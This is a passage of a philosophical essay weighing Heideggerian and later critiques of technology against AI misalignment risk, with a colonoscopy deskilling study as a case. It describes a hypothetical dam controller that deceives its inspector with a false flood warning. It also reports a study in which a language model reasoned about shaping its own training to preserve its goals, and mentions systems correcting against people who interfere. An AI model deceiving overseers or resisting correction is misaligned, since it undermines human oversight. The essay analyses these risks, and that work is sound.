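In *Non Things*, Han connects this with Heidegger's idea of a fundamental mood. For Heidegger, a mood determines how a whole situation appears to us. To someone bored in a town, nothing there seems worth doing. Wonder can make a familiar thing puzzling, and only then is there a question to think about. A computer receives its question as input and has no mood in which anything could strike it as puzzling. Han adds that philosophers need to be willing to play the idiot and leave the known paths, and that AI is "too intelligent" to do this.

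Dreyfus argued that machines can't do certain things, and some of the limits he claimed have turned out to be wrong. Han's argument is about what machines' achievements amount to, so no achievement counts against it. If Claude proved every open conjecture in number theory, Han could still say that nothing had gripped it. For the same reason, no one can use his argument to predict what such a machine will do next.

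It also depends on Han's premise that computers feel nothing. Thomson agrees, and compares a language model to a chair because there is nothing it is like to be either and neither cares about anything. He calls such a model a paradoxical Dasein without a "Da" (German for "there" or "here"), meaning that its texts seem to come from someone for whom there is a world, but do not. He reports that the philosopher David Chalmers sees a 25 per cent chance that computers will become conscious within a decade, at least to the level of other animals. Thomson thinks this is too high. Nobody has a test that would settle the matter, so Han's premise remains plausible but unproved.

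If Han is right, the main risk is that people will forget what computers lack and mistake calculation for all of thinking. Dreyfus feared this too, writing in 1972 that the risk was "subintelligent human beings", not superintelligent computers. He thought that people who model themselves on computers come to see their deepest concerns as a table of values to inspect and choose from, and that concerns treated this way soon lose their force. This is a concrete account of how people might come to see themselves as standing-reserve, and it doesn't depend on what computers can do.

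### Recursive machines and the end of time

The Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui thinks that critics who say machines don't understand are often thinking of the wrong kind of machine. In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, Hui (2023) discusses a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle proposed in 1980. Searle imagined himself locked in a room, answering messages in Chinese by following instructions in English. People outside might think he spoke Chinese, although he would not understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer can follow instructions perfectly and still understand nothing.

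Hui objects that this describes an eighteenth-century automaton, in which each cause has one effect and a single broken gear stops the whole mechanism. Today's machines are recursive, meaning that they use the results of their operations to change later ones. A learning machine, for example, makes a guess, registers the error and adjusts its next guess. Drawing on his book *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019), Hui argues that Kant made the organism the model for philosophy, in opposition to mechanism, and that cybernetics has since undone this opposition by building machines that regulate themselves.

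Hui is right that feedback makes machines far more capable than clockwork, but this doesn't answer Searle. As Hui mentions, logicians proved that recursive functions and Turing machines, the standard model of rule-following computation, can compute the same things. With enough paper and time, Searle could therefore carry out every step of a learning program by hand, including the corrections, and still know no Chinese. Hui concedes part of this when he calls the machine's reflection purely formal.

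His point about feedback makes misalignment easier to understand. A system that corrects for whatever disturbs its results may also correct for people who interfere with it, which clockwork can't do. The dam controller does this with its false flood warning.

Hui considers the singularity a harmful myth when people present it as the near future. He starts from the historian of ideas Karl Löwith, who argued that modern philosophies of history secularise the biblical story of a final goal. Hui thinks the hope that technology will perfect humanity and the fear of a robot revolt both repeat this story and hide what is new about AI. He would rather people treated machines as prostheses that extend human abilities than as rivals. Thomson similarly finds a "barely displaced theological urge" in OpenAI's stated mission of building a superintelligence to solve humanity's problems.

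A forecast can be true even if it resembles a religious story, as some writing about the singularity does. The argument for misalignment also doesn't require a final event in history, since the dam controller would dry out the river without one.

### Goals without thinking

The argument for misalignment risk depends on a system pursuing goals competently, meaning that its actions tend to bring about the same result in many different circumstances, even when something gets in the way. A chess program, for example, finds a way to win against nearly any defence, although it has no feelings about the game. If a system could do the same with power stations, bank accounts and the people who supervise it, a badly chosen goal would be dangerous whether or not Han would call its calculations thinking.

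Dreyfus's argument bears on this risk because a machine that can't tell what is relevant can't get far with any goal outside a micro-world. His argument becomes less reassuring as machines get better at judging relevance. Han's argument offers no reassurance, and a lack of feeling may even make the risk worse. Shakeri describes a middle manager who brings in algorithmic work schedules and feels that something is deeply wrong even while she does it correctly. Her unease might make her stop, but a system without care, in the sense of things mattering to it, has no such unease.

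In 2025, Thomson found no evidence that AI systems were devising their own ends, and he wondered why a system that cares about nothing would do so. He thought it "more plausible" that they would invent surprising means or subgoals. The safety laboratory Apollo Research later reported, in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted.

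The report does not refute Thomson. GLM-5.3 apparently took its ends from its developers, or from its beliefs about them, and added the subgoal of preserving those ends, which is the kind of intermediate goal Bostrom predicted. The behaviour was only occasional, and a model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what drives its actions. But the report does show that a model can treat its own training as something to influence, without instructions to do so. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. A model that had misunderstood its developers would preserve the wrong goals.

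Thomson's contrast between ends that people program and ends that machines devise also omits the ends that training produces by accident, which worry many alignment researchers. A system needs no motive to invent such an end, because training has already produced it.

How bad human extinction would be by Heidegger's measure depends partly on whether machines think. If a machine had a world of its own, things would still show up for someone after the last human died. If Han and Thomson are right that machines have no world, a machine that killed everyone would end revealing altogether. Heideggerians who deny that machines can think therefore have more reason to fear misalignment than those who don't.

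### Is alignment a pseudo-problem?

Shakeri draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that the project of building general intelligence confuses calculation with care, and that alignment is a pseudo-problem once people treat AI as equipment. Shakeri compares AI to Heidegger's hammer, which a carpenter stops noticing while the work goes well. Rather than trying to teach AI values, which nobody would do with a hammer, engineers should "calibrate the instrument" so that it reliably serves a particular person, who bears the moral responsibility. Shakeri counts a model's false statement as a malfunction rather than a lie.

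This is useful advice about moral blame, but calibrating a system until it reliably does what someone needs is a large part of what alignment researchers do. Shakeri's own examples show why this is hard. A triage program meant to cut costs succeeds by denying care to expensive patients, and a recommendation system meant to hold people's attention promotes outrage because that holds it best. Shakeri accepts the usual diagnosis that the objective is badly specified, but adds that the deeper fault is that these systems can't consider whether they should be optimising at all. If that is so, people have to make that decision, and they need machines that will comply with it.

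Shakeri also holds that only someone who can suffer from a wrong decision should make decisions with irreversible consequences. This is a good rule for a hospital or a dam, but it works only if the people in charge know what is happening, and the dam controller's false flood warning misleads them.

The hammer comparison also fits badly with Heidegger's thinking. His hammer comes from *Being and Time* (1927), where a tool makes sense within a workshop and a carpenter's projects. In his later essay on technology, his example was an airliner held ready as standing-reserve, and in the *Spiegel* interview he said that modern technology is no longer a tool. On his account, people can't take AI out of enframing by deciding to regard it as a hammer.

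Most of Shakeri's paper treats AI as enframing. Attention, for instance, forces every word onto a single scale, where the words compete for weight. In the sentence about the surgeon, if the score for "asked" rises from 1 to 3, the weight of "surgeon" falls from 0.84 to 0.49, even though its own score stays the same. Shakeri rightly presents this as a structural parallel rather than proof, since any weighted average behaves the same way. But if the parallel holds, it holds equally when the software works so smoothly that nobody notices it.

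Shakeri's best answer is releasement, which the paper also recommends. Data scientists would keep building models but would learn to recognise when not to optimise something or deploy a system. That requires them to keep noticing the tool, which is hard to reconcile with the hammer that disappears in use. Releasement is also an attitude people take, so it doesn't change the machine. The dam controller will still score higher if it deceives the inspector, even when the townspeople regard it as a mere instrument.

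## Does all modern technology share one essence?

### The Bremen lecture

The case for enframing as the deeper danger assumes that all modern technology has one essence, which no design or policy can alter. A lecture Heidegger gave in Bremen in December 1949, which he later reworked into *The Question Concerning Technology*, shows where this assumption can lead. Both versions say that farming has become a mechanised food industry, but the lecture includes a claim he left out of the essay, that farming was now "in essence the same as the fabrication of corpses in gas chambers". He put starvation by blockade and the manufacture of hydrogen bombs on the same list.

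In an exchange of letters in *The New York Review of Books*, a reader named Heinly and the historian Gordon agree that the sentence is missing from the essay. The original lecture came out only in 1994, long after Heidegger's death, and nobody has established why he dropped the passage. Gordon calls the comparison morally obtuse because industrial farming feeds millions of people who would otherwise starve, whereas the gas chambers existed to kill. He adds that Heidegger never calls the genocide murder. The phrase "fabrication of corpses" leaves out the killers and makes the killing sound like a mechanical process.

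Suppose one AI system marks possible tumours on a scan, and another marks people in drone footage for a missile to hit. Both turn images into data to sort and act on, so both belong under enframing. Anyone deciding which of them to build or ban needs another concept to tell them apart.

The philosopher Babette Babich, in *Constellating Technology*, grants that the comparison is offensive but reads it as a description of how modern technology makes people see everything as stock. Grain and corpses both become output, and the horror is that the difference between them disappears. She connects the sentence with the next Bremen lecture, where Heidegger asks three times whether the victims of the camps die. He answers that they become items in a standing-reserve, and Babich takes him to mean that they lost even a death of their own. He also insists in that lecture that "the same" is never "the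 identical". Although he is discussing something else there, a defender can borrow the distinction to say that a farm and a death camp share an essence while differing in every way that matters morally.

This clears Heidegger of claiming that farming is as bad as genocide. Accepting it also means conceding the objection, because everything that matters morally now lies outside the concept of enframing. The camp administrators did treat people as inventory, and enframing may partly explain how they came to do so. But hospitals also keep inventories of patients, and we need some other idea, such as murder, to explain why only the camps were a crime. Heidegger doesn't supply one, and in the second passage he goes straight from the camps to the millions then starving in China.

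### Heidegger's politics

Heidegger joined the Nazi Party on 1 May 1933, ten days after his election as rector of the University of Freiburg. According to *Martin Heidegger and Nazism*, an archived encyclopaedia article, he resigned as rector in April 1934, stayed in the party until the end of the war, and was then banned from teaching until 1951. Thomson notes that he opposed the Nazis' biological racism and hoped in vain to lead their revolution to a second, philosophical awakening. But his private notebooks contain antisemitism of another kind. *Anti-Semitism, Anti-Marxism, and Technophobia* quotes a passage from the 1940s in which he calls Jewry the "principle of destruction" in the age of metaphysics. According to Gordon, Heidegger blamed Jews for helping to spread the "empty rationality" of the technological age, and so for the logic that destroyed them.

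Heidegger's Nazism doesn't make his arguments invalid. Readers can check his examples of the Rhine and the forester for themselves, and people who detest his politics have used them well. His politics matters where readers have to rely on his judgement. They have to do so with enframing, because it is a claim about what a whole age has in common and he offers few ways to test it. A writer in The New York Review of Books argues that his Nazism acted out some of his deepest philosophical convictions, and reports that Heidegger agreed when his former student Karl Löwith suggested as much in 1936. Heidegger misread his own decade so badly that his reading of the modern age needs independent support. His notebooks also show that someone who explains everything by a single essence may go looking for a people to blame for it.

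### Stiegler on remedy and poison

The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) shared Heidegger's worry about technology but denied that there is any pure thinking for it to threaten. In the first volume of *Technics and Time* (1994), he starts from a Greek myth. Epimetheus gives fur, claws and speed to the animals and has nothing left for humans, so his brother Prometheus steals fire and technical skill for them. Stiegler takes this to mean that humans had no complete nature before they had tools. A flint or a book also preserves what one generation has learned, and the next generation grows up thinking with it. Someone who works out a proof on paper usually couldn't have thought it all through before writing it down.

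Heidegger advised people to preserve meditative thinking alongside calculation. On Stiegler's view, meditative thinking has its own techniques, such as writing and slow reading, so people who want to protect it have to choose techniques that support it.

Stiegler calls every technique a pharmakon, a Greek word for both remedy and poison. Plato applied it to writing, which preserves what people know but also lets them stop exercising their memories. Stiegler calls the poison in automation proletarianisation. Marx described how a craftsman's know-how passes into a machine, which the worker then merely tends. In *Automatic Society* (2015), Stiegler argues that people are losing theoretical knowledge in the same way. One of his examples is Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, who admitted to Congress after the 2008 crash that he had found a flaw in his model of how markets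 work.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) offers a test. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The date of an examination determined whether the AI was used, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the AI.

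| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after the AI arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With the AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower than before. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

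The AI seems to have raised detection by 2.9 points compared with unaided examinations in the same months. Detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than the doctors had managed before it arrived, although that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of such systems because exposure to AI had already weakened the unaided doctors in the comparison group. If so, AI would fit Stiegler's idea of a pharmakon well, as a remedy that looks good partly because it has weakened the alternative.

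But the study can't show that AI caused the fall. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used the system. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, who may have differed from the earlier patients. Detection fell furthest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as we would expect if those rates had been partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was to blame.

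Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and focused when working without it. That would be a change of habit, perhaps easy to reverse, whereas proletarianisation is a loss of knowledge. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to follow doctors for years and see whether detection recovers once the AI is gone.

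In either case, hospitals could address the problem by having the system show its findings only after the doctor has finished looking. They could also schedule regular days without the system and tell doctors how they did. Stiegler wanted changes in the law as well. He proposed that people use the time saved by automation to build new knowledge, supported by an income modelled on the French insurance scheme that pays performing artists between jobs.

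Alignment researchers have their own reason to care about lost skills, since people can correct a machine only if they can recognise its mistakes. An inspector at the dam who has looked only at a dashboard for ten years might not know what a healthy river looks like. Heidegger would probably have seen all these measures as more management. But if Stiegler is right that humans have always lived by techniques, managing those techniques well is part of any decent human life.

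### Hui on technological diversity

Hui objects that Heidegger recognises only two kinds of technology, the old Greek kind and the modern one. He thinks there have been many, which he calls cosmotechnics, the ways cultures join their moral and cosmic order through technical activity. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), he discusses a butcher from the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic. The butcher has used the same knife for nineteen years without dulling it, because he follows the gaps already in the ox. A ruler who watches him says he has learned from the butcher how to care for life. The butcher is extremely efficient, but he describes his skill as following the Way.

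Hui argues in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019) that European ships and weapons spread one kind of technology around the world, and that other societies had to adopt it to compete. People now place every country on a single "global time-axis" that ends in superintelligence. Hui wants societies to take over modern technology and turn it in different directions. He doesn't propose that they slow down, and points out that in physics a change of direction is also acceleration.

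Heidegger told Der Spiegel that a reversal of the technological world could come only from the place where that world arose. He ruled out "the adoption of Zen Buddhism" or other Eastern experiences of the world, because he held that only thought of the same origin can transform thinking. He gave the Germans a special part in this because he thought their language had an inner relationship with Greek. He offered no real argument for the rule about origins, and Christianity, which reached Rome from Judea and transformed European thought, is one obvious counterexample. Hui wants people to work with their own traditions, and isn't asking Europeans to take up Zen. He also warns that talk of locality can slide into nationalism.

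Hui's recent work on AI deals more with what machines should be for than with how they might differ. In *The University Within the Limits of Automated Knowledge* (2026), he expects AI to produce more knowledge than people can, and accepts that universities will have to change. But he rejects reorganising them around industry's plans for AI, or dropping the humanities because they add little to the economy. He draws on Kant's *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), which defends philosophy against theology, law and medicine. Kant joked that people want those faculties to get them into heaven after a wicked life, win their lawsuits when they have broken the law and keep them healthy however they live. Hui hears the same promises in talk of AI that will let students skip lectures and still graduate with honours. He sees the university as a place where people argue about what is reasonable. E-flux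 journal's *Issue 161* (2026), which introduces the essay, presents the impossibility of fully automating this education as the absolute limit of rule by AI.

Hui also distinguishes adapting to a tool from adopting it. People adapt when they fit their habits to an interface, and they adopt a tool when they make it serve their own ends. Hui recommends that AI serve human flourishing, an idea he takes from Aristotle, and he defends reason with the help of Kant. His remedy for Western technology is therefore largely Western itself, which is closer to Heidegger's rule than one would expect. Hui doesn't explain how an AI built on another cosmotechnics would work, and training a language model to quote the *Zhuangzi* would not make it a different kind of technology.

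It is also unclear whose cosmotechnics a developer should follow. In *The Thinking Machine*, a response to Hui's book *Kant Machine*, Lee (2026) agrees with Hui that alignment can't be a neutral encoding of values everyone shares, but warns that appeals to national or cultural values can treat divided communities as homogeneous. A developer who wanted to build a Chinese AI would have to choose among Daoists, party officials and factory workers, who don't all want the same thing. Lee concludes that alignment is political and depends on how people negotiate norms and hold the institutions behind AI to account.

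Competition between states is a harder problem, and Hui supplies much of the evidence for it. He cites Oswald Spengler on how Japan learned Western technology and then outdid its teachers in its 1904–5 war against Russia. In his 2026 essay, Hui describes a global competition over microchips, rare earths and data centres.

Suppose two states can each build either the most powerful AI possible or a less powerful kind that suits their own idea of a good life. If both build the less powerful kind, each scores 3. If only one does, it scores 1 and its rival scores 4. If both build the most powerful AI, each scores 2. Whatever the other state does, each scores higher by building the most powerful AI (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so both build it and score 2, although both would have preferred 3.

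To escape this result, the states would need an agreement and a way to check that the other side was keeping it, both familiar aims of AI governance. The pressure is strong for weapons but much weaker for schools and care homes, where a country risks little by going its own way. Even there, developers tend to build on the same few large models, so there may be less room for diversity than Hui hopes. But rivalry can explain why AI systems become alike without assuming a common essence. If that explanation is right, a treaty could help, whereas Heidegger thought that no human action could directly counter enframing.

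### Looking at particular devices

The American philosopher Don Ihde (1934–2024) gave up the search for an essence of technology. He founded postphenomenology, which the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek developed further. Its central idea is mediation, the way a particular device shapes what its users perceive and do. In one of Verbeek's examples, an ultrasound scan presents the foetus as separate from the mother and as a possible patient, and the parents may face a decision about its birth that their own parents never had to make. No general theory of modern technology would have predicted these effects, which Verbeek found by examining what the scan shows and how clinics use it.

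Ihde distinguished four relations between people and devices. All four can occur in one examination with the polyp detector in the Polish clinics, a simple AI assistant.

| Relation | What the user does | Everyday example | In the examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Perceives the world through the device and hardly notices it | Glasses | The doctor sees the bowel through the camera |
| Hermeneutic | Reads the device to learn about the world | A thermometer | The doctor reads a marker on the screen as the sign of a growth |
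| Alterity | Deals with the device as if it were someone else | A toy robot | The doctor treats the marker as a colleague's second opinion |
| Background | Lives or works in conditions that the device sets, without attending to it | Central heating | The AI processor switches on automatically because of the date |

The distinctions help with design. A doctor who reads the marker as a sign still has to search the rest of the screen, while one who treats the system as a colleague may leave part of the search to it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used AI to detect polyps. Showing the marker only after the doctor's own search would change the doctor's relation to the system without changing the detection software.

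But Ihde's scheme describes devices in use, and the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas on days when the AI was off. If the AI caused this, it had changed how they looked at the bowel even when they weren't using it, which none of his four relations quite covers.

A Heideggerian would say that case studies leave out the way of revealing that the designer, the doctor and the researcher all share. Heidegger's claim is about that shared way of revealing, so differences between devices don't refute him. In the Polish study, the doctors appear as detection rates, and the dispute is over which arrangement yields more. Someone who compares two kinds of marker takes this way of revealing for granted.

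That is a fair warning, but a shared feature need not be an essence. Trees in a plantation all stand in rows because somebody planted them that way. Hospitals measure how often doctors find adenomas because patients whose doctors find more of them are less likely to develop bowel cancer, an outcome patients care about too. If a hospital began judging its doctors by this number alone, its managers could change the policy.

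The Heideggerian should also say what would count against a common essence. One possible test is to look for clinics where doctors use the same devices as other clinics but still treat patients as more than cases to process. Heidegger's idea of releasement implies that such clinics could exist. If they do, researchers can study what makes them different, which may well be something others can copy, such as longer appointments or better training.

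Verbeek wants designers to anticipate how a device will shape its users and to take responsibility for that influence. This is close to alignment work, although much alignment testing concerns what the model does. Verbeek's approach would add tests of what people do after months of using the model, including how well they work without it.
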